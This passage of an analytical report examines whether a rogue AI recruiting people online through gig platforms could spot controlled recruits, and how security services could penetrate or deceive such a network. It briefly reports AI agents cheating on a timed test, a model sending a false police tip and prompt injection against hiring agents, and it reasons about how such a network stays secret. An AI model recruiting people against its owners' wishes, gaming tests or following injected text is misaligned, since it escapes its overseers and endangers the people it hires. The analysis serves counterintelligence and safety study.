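Official counts of the known recruits also differ. In November 2026 the SBU said that Russia had recruited 365 minors since 2024, or 26.4 per cent of all recruits, implying a total of about 1,380. But InternetUA's *Спецслужби Росії завербували 365 неповнолітніх українців* (2026) also reports that since the full-scale invasion in 2022, prosecutors had notified only 45 minors that they were suspects, and courts had convicted 23 of them. Part of the gap may be children under 14, whom Ukraine does not prosecute, and the SBU and prosecutors may define recruitment differently.

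The SBU's total works out to one known recruit for every 13 chatbot reports. This ratio isn't a refusal rate, because many people may report the same recruiter and many others never report.

### The murder of Arkady Babchenko

A handler who pays for proof may receive a fake. The best-known example began with a meeting between two acquaintances rather than a Telegram message, but the man accused of ordering the crime, like an online handler, was far away and had to rely on what he was told.

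In April 2018 Borys Herman, a Ukrainian arms manufacturer, asked Oleksiy Tsymbaliuk, a former priest who had volunteered in the war in eastern Ukraine, to kill several people, starting with Arkady Babchenko, a Russian journalist living in Kyiv. Tsymbaliuk went straight to the SBU, which had him record his meetings with Herman, according to the BBC's *The inside story of the faked murder that fooled the world*.

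On 29 May a make-up artist made Babchenko up with pig's blood, and an ambulance took him to the mortuary. Tsymbaliuk texted Herman that the job was done and told him to check the news. He didn't need to send a photograph as proof, because journalists around the world were reporting the death. Ukraine's prime minister blamed Russia, and the killing came up at the UN Security Council. The SBU presented Babchenko alive about 20 hours after his staged death.

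The SBU had planned to wait longer before arresting Herman, but the publicity was enormous and he had bought a plane ticket to Italy. It arrested him before he could pay the rest of the $30,000 fee. Tsymbaliuk had received $14,000, plus $1,000 for weapons, according to DW's *The thriller that is Babchenko's staged murder*. Hromadske's *1 year since Babchenko's murder* reports that the SBU chief said the Russians had paid the middleman $40,000. That is hard to reconcile with messages the SBU released, in which Herman says he has no money left and needs $15,000 for the killer.

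Herman wrote those messages to Vyacheslav Pivovarnik, a Ukrainian who, according to the SBU, lived in Russia and passed on the orders. If the messages are authentic, they suggest that Pivovarnik believed the next morning that the murder was real. The BBC could not reach him, and the evidence that he worked for Russian intelligence comes from the SBU. Herman claimed that he had been working for Ukraine too and had always known the killing would be fake, but he gave the BBC no firm evidence. The SBU's chief said Herman later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to four and a half years (Euronews, 2018).

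The SBU justified the deception by saying that Herman received a list of 47 further targets only after the news of the death. Officials had first spoken of 30 names. Sonia Koshkin, a journalist on the list, believes the SBU added the other 17, including hers, to frighten people. The SBU insists the list is the original. The SBU already knew about the plot and did not need to stage a murder to save Babchenko's life, so the case for deceiving his friends and foreign governments depends heavily on that list.

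### Half a million dollars for a video

Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, which is separate from the SBU, staged another death in December 2025, that of Denis Kapustin. He commands the Russian Volunteer Corps, a unit of Russians fighting for Ukraine, and the Anti-Defamation League calls him a neo-Nazi. On 27 December his unit announced that a Russian drone had killed him. On 1 January HUR revealed that he was alive, after what it called a month-long operation to find out who had ordered his assassination.

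The proof was a video, which HUR released the next day. It shows a drone hitting a minibus shortly after Kapustin gets in, and then the minibus burning, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's military intelligence faked the death of Denis Kapustin* (2026). HUR says the Russian services believed the video and paid $500,000.

The public deception lasted five days and fooled both the Russian bloggers who celebrated and the Ukrainians who mourned. The payment is much less certain. Meduza's *‘White Rex’ lives* (2026) says only that Ukrainian agents "allegedly" collected the money, and the broadcaster RFE/RL uses "purportedly". HUR says the Russians set the money aside for a killing, while RFE/RL mentions a public reward of the same size for information leading to Kapustin's capture. None of these accounts names the Russians who watched the video or shows a record of the transfer.

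If HUR is telling the truth, the Russians fell for a staged death seven years after the Babchenko case had made the method public. They had few ways to check, because they could not easily send someone to a Ukrainian mortuary. A burning car is far easier to stage than a murder, so a handler who pays strangers to commit arson is even more vulnerable to this kind of fraud.

### When the handler is a police officer

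In Britain, police have posed as handlers rather than recruits. Howard Phillips, an unemployed man from Essex, wanted to spy for Russia but was dealing with two undercover officers posing as Russian agents. He was willing to give them a former cabinet minister's personal details, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Man who attempted to be Russian spy convicted of National Security Act offence*. At a coffee shop he told them to say "mother" instead of "Moscow", according to the Crown Prosecution Service. A jury convicted him in July 2025, and in November he was sentenced to seven years in prison, as UK Defence Journal's *Essex man jailed for offering to spy for Russia* (2025) reports.

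Phillips's case shows that a recruit has as much trouble identifying the handler as the handler has identifying the recruit. If would-be saboteurs suspect that any Russian who writes to them may be a police officer, recruitment becomes harder even where the police are not involved. Counter Terrorism Policing's *An Essex man who offered himself as a spy* adds another deterrent, warning that people who work for Russia are often paid nothing. Phillips volunteered and met the officers in person, so his case doesn't show how many of Russia's online recruits the police have found.

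Russia says Ukraine recruits Russian teenagers in the same way. According to Meduza's *FSB says Ukrainian intelligence is recruiting Russians for sabotage via popular Telegram* (2026), the FSB claims that Ukrainian intelligence finds young Russians through a Telegram dating bot. The agency says 46 of the bot's users, aged 12 to 22 and detained since July 2025, set fires and attacked police officers on Ukrainian orders. Russia's Investigative Committee, a separate agency, says the recruiters typically posed as young women. The method is plausible, but the number calls for caution because the FSB has the same reasons as the SBU to advertise its arrests, and because Wiswesser describes Russian spy cases made to order.

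## Could an AI that recruits strangers tell which of them are controlled?

Like the Russian officers who recruit Ukrainians on Telegram, an AI system that recruited people online would never meet them. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, already hire people this way for ordinary errands, so there is some evidence of what they can find out about the people they hire.

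### The people AI agents already hire

The website RentAHuman opened in February 2026 to let AI agents hire people for physical jobs. An agent can search the listed workers, post a task, choose an applicant and release payment after receiving proof of the work. According to Semafor, early offers included $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 postings that were publicly visible on 20 February. The platform labels accounts by whether they connect through the website or through software, and accounts that connect through software had posted 99 of the 303 (32.7 per cent). One of these accounts posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart. Another told workers to send their results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer, a mistake few people would make.

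The median pay was $25 per worker. The two researchers read every posting separately, compared their judgements and identified six kinds of abuse:

- opening online accounts in bulk;
- impersonating somebody in job interviews;
- gathering information about places and people;
- buying social media followers;
- getting around login codes;
- collecting referral bonuses by fraud.

The task in one posting was to find and approach a named person in San Francisco. These six groups contain 35 entries, but Mehta and Deshkumar elsewhere count 51 abusive postings, so the total is uncertain.

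The study covers two weeks just after the launch, and more than half of the postings date from the first five days. Workers had filled under 3 per cent of the places on offer. The 32.7 per cent figure does not measure how many employers were AIs, because a person can post through software and an AI that uses a web browser looks like a person.

Later figures have the same problem. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) covers 779 tasks listed at the end of May. Of these, 72 had a label naming an agent or bot as the employer, but nobody can verify those labels. According to *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), the founder, Alexander Liteplo, said in October that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. That month somebody earned $70 for standing in a Budapest square with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job", although a Hungarian artist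 had placed the order.

### Has an AI recruited people for its own ends?

There is no confirmed public case of an AI recruiting people for goals its owners did not approve. Mehta and Deshkumar describe agents pursuing such goals as only "partially observed". Their examples are a coding assistant's account that hired people for software work, and an agent called Clawdia whose goal was for a man in Barcelona to receive a cold soft drink at exactly 19:30. They could not rule out a human operator behind either one. Semafor mentions an agent that paid someone to deliver more beer to a convention that was running low, but the agent was helping to run the convention, so this was part of its job.

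The best-known supposed AI employer is a bot called Memeothy, which had reportedly hired several people. Artificial Studio (2026), a company blog summarising an investigation by the German newspaper *Die Zeit*, discusses Memeothy under the heading "The bot that wasn't". In *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, Becher (2026) writes that a WIRED reporter who offered himself for hire also found human founders closely managing supposedly independent bots to promote their start-ups.

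A real case might be hard to recognise, because workers see the errand but not its purpose. *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, an article by an Iranian lawyer in JURIST, describes how an AI agent could split the surveillance of one person into small jobs for people who never learn of each other.

### What the platform checks about workers

Anyone can join RentAHuman by listing a location, skills and an hourly rate. A verified account costs $9.99 a month, and Futurism's *Just Like Him* reports that Liteplo presented the verification badge as his answer to scams. The lawyer writing for JURIST learned while signing up that no paid tasks were available in Iran, so the platform at least filters by country.

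An agent can look up a worker's profile, reviews and cryptocurrency addresses, according to the software guide reproduced in Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp*. On its home page, RentAHuman advises customers to check a worker's verification and choose someone, or "let your AI agent make the match". The worker may know even less about the employer, since an agent can register with only a name and email address.

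Most of the checking happens after the job. In YeckehZaare's sample, 37.1 per cent of tasks required a photograph, 30.9 per cent proof of identity and 10.7 per cent proof of location. Tasks labelled as coming from agents required photographs more often than the others did, but required proof of location less often. These tasks came from only 20 account names, so the differences may reflect the habits of a few customers.

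Proof of identity doesn't always show who is doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for online AI-training jobs, and Indicator found companies that pay people to rent out identity-verified LinkedIn profiles. North Koreans have gotten remote jobs at American companies by using AI to polish their biographies and coaching American stand-ins through interviews, according to Fortune (2025).

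A controlled recruit doesn't need these tricks. Even a perfect identity check would have passed Art Lindberg, a dangle who used his real name and career.

### How well do language models detect lies?

Most research on automated lie detection tests whether a program can pick out the false statements in a written or transcribed set. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 3,653 such programs. They averaged 74.4 per cent accuracy on sets in which half the statements were lies, where guessing would score 50. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, did slightly worse than much simpler programs. Unaided people, including professionals, often do no better than chance.

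An AI recruiter using these methods would probably be less than 74.4 per cent accurate. Accuracy fell by almost five points on average when researchers tested a program on data from a different source. In some studies, programs that had learned to spot false opinions did no better than chance on false statements about intentions, which are mostly what a recruiter needs to judge.

The studies also looked at a different kind of lie. About 42 per cent used fake reviews, and nearly two-thirds looked at outright invention. A double agent can tell the truth about their name, job and town and leave out one conversation with the police. Researchers have studied omissions much less.

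However, Loconte and colleagues searched for studies in March 2025, so their average is weak evidence of how well the far more capable models of late 2026 would do. They also note that researchers mostly used large language models without training them for this task.

Language models have also tended to judge too many statements true. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) reports this bias in the models it tested, including GPT-4o, when given simple instructions. Asking small models to reason step by step made them more likely to judge statements false, but the larger models kept the bias and were not notably more accurate. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models judged too many statements true even after researchers told them what share were lies.

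The same paper cites accuracy only slightly above chance for hotel reviews and opinions about friends, but nearly 80 per cent for testimony in real trials. Researchers often use the court's decision to determine who lied in a trial, so a program may partly be learning what judges believe. The trial figure may therefore be less useful to a recruiter than it looks.

A bias towards classing recruits as genuine can improve a program's accuracy. If nine recruits in ten are genuine, a program that classes every recruit as genuine will be right 90 per cent of the time, though it will never catch a controlled one. Loconte and colleagues estimate that the average lie detector would be right only 83.6 per cent of the time on such a group.

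### An AI officer to meet the walk-ins

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), published in the CIA's journal, is more optimistic and proposes using AI for asset validation. Mulligan is a RAND researcher who served in the CIA from 2008 to 2014, including as a case officer. He cites a 2025 system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98 per cent accuracy by analysing tiny facial movements, gaze and head position. He adds that this was in a laboratory and that performance in the field would "doubtless be less impressive".

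Mulligan also wants CIA stations to consider letting an "AI officer" handle the first contact with walk-ins. Most walk-ins, he writes, are deranged, fabricators, dangles or otherwise unhelpful, but a station can't risk turning away an important source, so its officers end up meeting dangerous people. After what happened at Khost, that danger is a good reason to use AI for the first contact. Mulligan thinks current technology can help identify problem cases, but says only that better systems "may" one day identify sophisticated ones such as dangles.

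In Mulligan's plan, the AI helps a station that also has human officers and the CIA's files. It would advise the officers on whether to meet someone, and they could then use the meeting to correct its mistakes. An AI recruiter working alone would have to rely on the screening. It would also need recruits to appear on video, which they could alter.

Mulligan argues that AI fakes are a reason to trust electronic messages less than face-to-face conversation. An AI that recruits online receives only electronic messages.

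### Screening 1,000 recruits

Suppose 1,000 people answer an AI's adverts, and 100 of them are controlled. The AI screens them with a test that is right 74.4 per cent of the time for both genuine and controlled recruits, and rejects everyone the test flags. It catches 74 of the controlled recruits and accepts 26. It also turns away 230 genuine recruits, who make up three-quarters of the people it rejects.

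| Controlled recruits among the 1,000 | Controlled recruits accepted | Genuine recruits rejected | Controlled share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 253 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 26 | 230 | 4% |
| 500 | 128 | 128 | 26% |
| 900 | 230 | 26 | 76% |

In the top row, the AI rejects 253 willing people to catch seven controlled ones, and might do better to skip the test. In the bottom row, most of the people who pass are controlled. The CIA's networks in Cuba and East Germany may have been at least as bad.

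The AI would not know which row of the table described its recruits. It could try to infer this from the number of people the test flags, which is 261 in the top row and 305 in the second. But if the test wrongly flagged 30 per cent of genuine recruits instead of 25.6, it would flag about 304 people with only ten controlled. A small error in the AI's estimate of this rate would therefore make a group with ten controlled recruits look like one with 100.

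Suppose 100 of the 1,000 recruits were controlled. A more lenient test that caught 60 of them and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of the genuine recruits would have almost the same average accuracy. It would reject only about 100 genuine recruits but accept 40 controlled ones. A test that really was 98 per cent accurate would accept two controlled recruits and reject 18 genuine ones. If 900 of the 1,000 were controlled, even this test would do much worse, and about 16 per cent of the recruits it accepted would be controlled.

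All these figures apply only if controlled recruits are no better at lying than the people in the experiments. A security service could choose calm recruits and rehearse them, possibly against the same AI model.

### What an AI would do better than a case officer

Masterman set a limit of two major double agents for an MI5 officer. An AI could talk to all 1,000 recruits on the same evening and compare every answer with everything they had said earlier. Such comparisons would have helped SOE notice the pattern of missing security checks.

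An AI could also search public records and social media in many languages for every recruit, including the minor ones whom a busy officer would barely check. It would probably catch many impostors, as well as fabricators who forgot their own stories. It would be much less likely to catch a recruit whose story was true apart from one omission, or a group of recruits whose stories the controlling service kept consistent.

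The officers in the Abwehr and the CIA who defended bad agents had promotions to lose if a prized recruit turned out to be controlled. An AI has no promotion to lose, but if it needed people for a plan, it would have its own reason to keep trusting them, and the models tested so far already tend to do so.

### What it would lack

The CIA had little chance to question the KGB dangle Aleksandr Zhomov, because he controlled when and how they met. An AI that worked only online would have this problem with every recruit. It would also depend on photographs and documents that the recruits chose to send. It could hire a second stranger to check on the first, but that person might be controlled too.

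An AI that recruits strangers could offer them little protection. MI5 could spare a captured spy's life, and the CIA could offer Zhomov an escape. An AI with no country to send people to could not make a believable offer of that kind, so a frightened recruit would have more reason to turn to the police, who might offer protection or a lighter sentence.

An AI would also have no other service to consult. The CIA had the FBI's defector to identify Zhomov, and MI5 had the codebreakers. An AI's closest equivalent to a source inside the police would be access to their computers. That might be more useful than any interview, although a service could keep its double-agent files offline.

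Unlike human case officers, AI agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which an AI mistakes text in a message for an instruction and obeys it. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that a worker's profile or report could carry such text. They did not see this happen on RentAHuman, but a controlled recruit might be able to use the attack to change the AI's behaviour without first winning its trust.

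Ordinary persuasion has worked too. In 2025 Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office, and employees talked it into giving discounts and free goods. Later that year, in a similar trial in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, reporters gave the AI shopkeeper forged board minutes, and it stopped charging for its stock. Newer models would probably be harder to fool this way, but these customers were joking and had little to gain beyond free snacks, while a security service could spend months preparing a better forgery.

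### Would a more capable AI solve the problem?

The best argument for AI vetting is that humans do it poorly. If trained professionals often do no better than chance, a system that was right even 70 per cent of the time would be an improvement. AI has also advanced quickly at many other tasks that once seemed to need human judgement.

Loconte and colleagues suspect that lie detection has a ceiling of 70 to 75 per cent accuracy, because very different methods all reach about the same level: 70 per cent for experts who score statements by hand, 71 per cent for interviews designed to make lying harder, and 74.4 per cent for computers. A single statement may not contain enough evidence of lying for even a very skilled reader to do better.

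The 75 per cent ceiling may not apply to an AI that can ask its own questions. Accuracy was 56 per cent with ordinary interviews and 71 per cent with the demanding kind, so the questioner can affect how much a liar gives away. An AI recruiter could also follow someone for months instead of judging one statement.

Greater skill helps less when the other side can stage the evidence. Mulligan explains that fabricators used to struggle to produce convincing photographs and documents without an intelligence agency's help, and that AI now lets anyone do it. An AI recruiter might get good at spotting such fakes, but a security service can also arrange real events. MI5 set fire to a food store to make the Germans trust its agents, and a photograph of that fire would have passed any test for forgery.

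An AI would also find it hard to learn from its mistakes. Developers can train a program to recognise lies if they have many examples and know which are false. Only 12 per cent of the studies reviewed by Loconte and colleagues used statements that researchers could fully verify. An AI recruiter would have even less verified information, because it would rarely learn whether it had been right to reject someone, and it would record a controlled recruit who did the job well as a success.

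## How far could a security service penetrate a network recruited by an AI?

There is no confirmed case of an AI recruiting a network of people for its own ends, so the only evidence comes from networks with human handlers. Those cases suggest that a security service could quite easily get somebody into a large network, but would struggle to use that person to reach the rest of it.

A British arson case comes close to what an AI's recruits might experience. In June 2023 Dylan Earl, a young drug dealer from Leicestershire, joined a Telegram channel for the Wagner Group, a Russian private army, and was soon in touch with an account called Privet Bot. On 20 March 2024, men he had helped to recruit set fire to a London warehouse that sent supplies to Ukraine. The judge noted in his sentencing remarks (*Rex v Dylan Earl and others*, Central Criminal Court, 2025) that no Russian had crossed a border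 or risked capture. People presumably ran Privet Bot, but Earl knew it only as an online account.

### How many recruits before one of them talks?

If each recruit has a 5 per cent chance of reporting the AI to the police, whatever the others do, the chance that all 20 members of a network stay silent is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36 per cent. The chance of at least one report is therefore 64 per cent with 20 recruits, and it rises to 95 per cent with 60.

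A small group can easily stay silent. Ashton Evans, who first contacted Earl to buy cocaine, knew part of the warehouse's postcode three days before the fire. He encouraged Earl and hoped to make money himself, and a jury later convicted him of failing to disclose information about terrorist acts. If six people each have an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting, there is nearly a three-quarters chance that none of them will.

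The 5 per cent figure is invented, and for many recruits it would be too high. Some would not know there was anything to report. The three men who carried out the London arson knew they were committing a crime but not that it was for Wagner, and someone hired to photograph a shop would not suspect a crime at all. Others, like the Ukrainians who received forged summonses, think they are helping the authorities.

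Police may also ignore a report. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude sent a false tip through a police website, where a filter removed it as spam before detectives saw it. A true report about a computer program that hires strangers for odd errands might also look like spam.

The table shows how much each of these problems could matter on its own.

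| Assumption | Chance that a recruit makes a useful report | At least one from 20 recruits | At least one from 60 recruits | Recruits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every recruit may report, and police always act | 5% | 64% | 95% | about 60 |
| Police act on half the reports | 2.5% | 40% | 78% | about 120 |
| Recruits are sympathisers, a fifth as likely to report | 1% | 18% | 45% | about 300 |
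| Only one recruit in ten realises anything is wrong | 0.5% | 10% | 26% | about 600 |

An AI could not easily get both benefits in the last two rows from the same person. A sympathiser has to know something about the cause and so can tell the police more if caught, while a recruit who knows nothing can tell them little but has no loyalty.

The calculation also assumes that recruits decide independently, but they might not if they have all heard the same cover story. Suppose there is an even chance that the story is so convincing that nobody reports it, and otherwise each recruit has a 10 per cent chance of reporting. Each recruit's average chance of reporting is still 5 per cent, but the chance of at least one report from 60 recruits is about 50 per cent, and adding thousands more recruits would not raise it above that.

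But people who turn the offer down can report it too. An AI that had to approach ten people for each recruit would contact 600 to find 60. Even if each person approached had only a 1 per cent chance of telling the police, there would almost certainly be at least one report. The 18,000 reports to Ukraine's chatbot show that many people will tell the authorities about an approach when reporting is easy.

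### Getting somebody inside

A person who reports an approach can become a double agent only if they are willing to go back and pretend to cooperate. In a network of 60 people with a 5 per cent reporting rate, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one person reports. If a quarter of those who reported could go back, the chance of at least one double agent would be 53 per cent. Some reports are useful even if the person doesn't go back. The Security Service of Ukraine says that information from four teenagers who reported recruitment attempts prevented serious crimes and identified the Russians responsible.

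An arrested recruit has stronger reasons to cooperate. The three London arsonists were sentenced to between eight and ten years for the fire, although they had not known who was behind it. A recruit facing a similar sentence might gladly let the police take over the conversation with the handler. But the police would have to decide quickly whether to do so, because a week's silence is harder to explain for someone who normally answers within minutes than it was for a wartime parachutist, who could blame a broken radio.

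An arrest can produce a lot of evidence even if the suspect doesn't cooperate. According to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Men who organised Russia-backed arson at London warehouse jailed*, detectives extracted 56 gigabytes of data from Earl's phone, including 5,702 instant messages. They found his contact with Privet Bot and plans to attack two businesses in Mayfair. The messages showed that he had recruited Jake Reeves, who had recruited his friend Nii Mensah. Police arrested both men within nine days of arresting Earl.

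An undercover officer could answer an AI's advertisement. There seems to be no public case of this. In the Howard Phillips case, British officers did the reverse and posed as the Russians he wanted to work for. But Earl's messages suggest how easy it might be. While Earl was offering to pay for intelligence, an online contact said he was in the British armed forces and could get whatever was needed. Earl could not have known whether this contact was a soldier, a fantasist or a police officer.

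The officer would still have to get the job. On RentAHuman, a typical posting in February 2026 had 29 applicants. If the AI chose at random, one officer who also applied would have a one-in-30 chance, and ten officers with separate profiles would together have about a one-in-four chance. Mehta and Deshkumar studied the site, and one of them applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page. The researcher did the task and sent a screenshot, but the employer never accepted the application or paid.

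### What the platform knows

The platform's records would probably be more useful than any of these recruits. RentAHuman gives each account an identifier that the account holder cannot choose. Mehta and Deshkumar used these identifiers to find that the busiest software-connected account had used three different names. Workers have much less information about who is hiring them, because the site labelled the employer as human in 300 of the 303 postings, including all those that came through software.

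The payments also leave records. The lawyer who wrote about the site for JURIST found that it settled payments through ordinary cards and bank transfers. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) notes that an AI can hire people this way only if a user has given it card details or a login. A court order to the platform or the bank might therefore lead to that user, even if they didn't know what the AI was doing with the account.

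In this respect a platform resembles William Sebold's office in New York, which served several spy rings at once, but only if the platform looks for connections. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules, such as looking for requests to move the conversation elsewhere, and 51 of the 52 postings the rules picked out were abusive. But the researchers wrote the rules after sorting the postings, and the abuse was crude. Rules that check one posting at a time would miss a plan made up of individually innocent errands. Somebody would have to compare all the jobs from one account to find such a plan, and would still see only the jobs on that platform.

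### What one controlled recruit would reveal

A controlled recruit could tell the service what the AI asked for, when it wanted it and how much it paid. The requests would suggest what the AI was trying to do and what it did not yet know, as the Soviet questions to Donna Geiger about submarines did for the Soviets. The recruit would probably not know any other members of the network or where the AI was running.

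Much would depend on which jobs the recruit received. Suppose a plan involves 60 recruits, only five of whom have tasks that would reveal it. If the service controls three of the 60 and the AI assigns the work at random, the service has only a 23 per cent chance of seeing any of the five tasks. Recruits who bring in their friends, as Reeves and Mensah did, would make the network much easier to trace.

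Counterintelligence officers usually try to learn about the handler as well. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU detains FSB agent plotting assassination attempt* describes a man who communicated with his Russian handler through an anonymous chat. The agency still identified the handler and named him as a suspect. A human handler also has colleagues, habits and a career, which a service can use to follow him or persuade him to change sides. An AI has no body, home or career, so investigators would have to look for its computers, its accounts and the people who own them.

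A security service might not realise at first that it was dealing with an AI. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* describes an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. The company reported the theft of its data to the FBI, and the attackers turned out to be AI agents. A service that had turned a recruit into a double agent might similarly spend months looking for a foreign intelligence officer who did not exist.

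### Could a service feed an AI false results?

An AI that relied on its recruits' reports of what had happened could be deceived in much the same way as the Abwehr. Ukraine's recent staged killings are the closest modern examples, because the people paying for the murders had to judge the result from a distance. After faking the death of Denis Kapustin, Ukrainian military intelligence said it had also learned who ordered the murder and who was supposed to carry it out, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals anti-Kremlin militia commander reported dead is still alive* (2026).

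Remote handlers do check the work, though. Mensah streamed the London fire live to Earl, and the fire was in the news the same night. Earl's contacts still called the arson clumsy and apparently refused to pay the full fee.

An AI could compare a recruit's report with the news, or hire somebody else to check it. One automated system on RentAHuman already does something similar, apparently for harmless purposes. It posted seven jobs asking people to telephone an organisation, ask questions and send the answers back to a computer. Jobs that involved gathering or checking information typically paid $10, so an AI could afford to check a report many times, while a security service might need weeks to arrange a convincing fake.

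More checkers would not always help. If a service controlled one recruit in ten and the AI picked two checkers at random, the service would control both only about 1 per cent of the time. But if the service had really burned an empty building, even honest checkers would report a fire. The AI would need to find out what had been inside the building, which neighbours or passers-by could not tell it.

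The service would also have to anticipate what the AI would do next. If the AI believed a task had failed, it might assign it to somebody the service did not control. If it believed the task had succeeded, it might go on to a more dangerous stage of the plan. Officers can often guess how a human enemy will react because they have watched that enemy for years, but they would have no such experience with a new AI system.

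### Decoy offers

Investigators could also try to lure a rogue AI with honeypots, fake targets that computer security researchers already use to record what intruders do. *Hunting for AI Hackers* describes a network of seemingly poorly protected servers, which its researchers listed on search engines popular with hackers. The project uses prompt injection and measures response times to tell AI intruders from human ones.

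A decoy for an AI that needed human help might be a fake worker or a fake company offering something that few honest customers would want. AI safety researchers and enthusiasts have discussed such offers, including computing services sold with no questions about the customer. But curious people and other researchers would respond too. Suppose 1,000 customers contact a decoy and two are rogue AIs. A test that catches 90 per cent of rogue AIs and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else would flag about 22 customers, of whom only about two would be rogue AIs.

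Supporters of decoys argue that they would be useful even if they caught nothing, because an AI that knew about them would have to suspect every offer. The US Navy hoped its dangles would have the same effect on Soviet officers. Critics reply that a very capable AI would recognise the decoys, so catching nothing would be poor evidence that no rogue AI existed. Both could be right about different systems. In some security tests, AI models have noted that a target might be a trap and attacked it anyway.

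Investigators may not always need a decoy. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that thousands of AI agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. After the story was published, volunteers kept finding more sites where agents had gathered. Those agents weren't hiring people, but anyone could read their messages.

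### Who may let the operation run?

A service that controls one recruit could entrap other people in the network, though not the AI itself, because entrapment rules protect only people. The problem would arise if, for example, the AI told the controlled recruit to find two helpers and the service let the recruit do it. In American law, entrapment is a defence for someone whom the government persuaded to commit a crime they were not already inclined to commit. In English law it is not a defence, but a judge can stop a trial if the police created the crime.

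Police in the United States are already testing the use of chatbots to deceive suspects. Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots* describes Overwatch, a product whose chatbots pose as teenagers or sex workers to attract suspects, and raises the question of what happens if one of them pushes somebody into a crime. Police could use similar chatbots as fake recruits, although a chatbot could not do the work in person.

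Laws on informants may not cover this situation either. Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 defines a covert human source as someone who uses a relationship with a person to obtain information secretly, so an informant who dealt only with a computer program might fall outside it. A careful service would probably seek authorisation anyway, since the informant might meet other recruits or collect information about the program's owner. A 2021 British law allows certain public bodies to authorise informants to take part in crimes.

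Prosecuting anybody at the top could be difficult. Krook explains that under English law, a person who uses an unwitting helper to commit a crime is the main offender, but an AI is not a legal person and cannot be charged. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* summarises his review of 20 combinations of people and circumstances. Only one, a user who deliberately tricks an AI into planning a crime, clearly leads to criminal liability. In ten, liability depends on what the person knew or intended, and in the other nine there is none.

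Recruits would be easier to convict, at least of ordinary crimes such as arson. But many offences in Britain's National Security Act, under which Earl and Reeves were the first people to face charges in court, require a link to a foreign power, and an AI that worked for no government would not provide one. The judge in their case ruled that an arson could have a terrorist connection even if the arsonist did not know its purpose. The purpose in that case was Wagner's, and it is unclear how a court would apply the ruling if the only planner was an AI.

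With a trial less likely, a service would have more reason to keep the operation going, and someone would have to decide how much risk to accept. Ukrainian services once let a suspect organise attempts to kill a journalist and an army press officer while the services controlled the operation, according to Ukrinform's *SBU uncovers Russian intelligence operative planning series of terrorist attacks*. This is dangerous even when officers know who has the weapon. It would be more dangerous if an AI ran the network, because officers might control one recruit while another they didn't know about received the same order.

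The company that made the AI might be able to switch it off, which would be like arresting a spy. This would stop that copy at once, but it could end the service's best chance of finding other copies or recruits. A body like Britain's Twenty Committee could weigh such choices, but it would need people who understood the AI well enough to judge what it might do if it kept running.

### Weak point or willing helpers?

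A good deal of evidence supports the view that human helpers would be an AI's weak point. Helpers need to be paid, and they talk, get arrested, keep incriminating messages on their phones and bring in their friends. A security service needs only one who will cooperate, so the AI has to guard against betrayal by any of them.

Others expect an AI to find helpers who would not want to betray it, because they might share its goals or be attached to it. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told his AI companion on the Replika app that he planned to kill the Queen, and its replies encouraged him. He was caught at Windsor Castle with a crossbow. The judge accepted that the chatbot had influenced him but noted that he had wanted to kill her before those conversations. His case is therefore better evidence that people can become attached to a chatbot than that they will carry out its plans.

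Disloyal helpers may not matter much if they are easy to replace. In a CNN report carried by KRDO, Gabrielius Landsbergis, a former Lithuanian foreign minister, compares catching Russia's online recruits to whack-a-mole. An AI could look for replacements faster than any human recruiter, though each new person it approached could report it. A more capable AI might also check its recruits' work more carefully, or need fewer recruits.

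The number of helpers may matter most. Even if each has a 5 per cent chance of going to the police, a plan that needs only three has an 86 per cent chance of staying secret.
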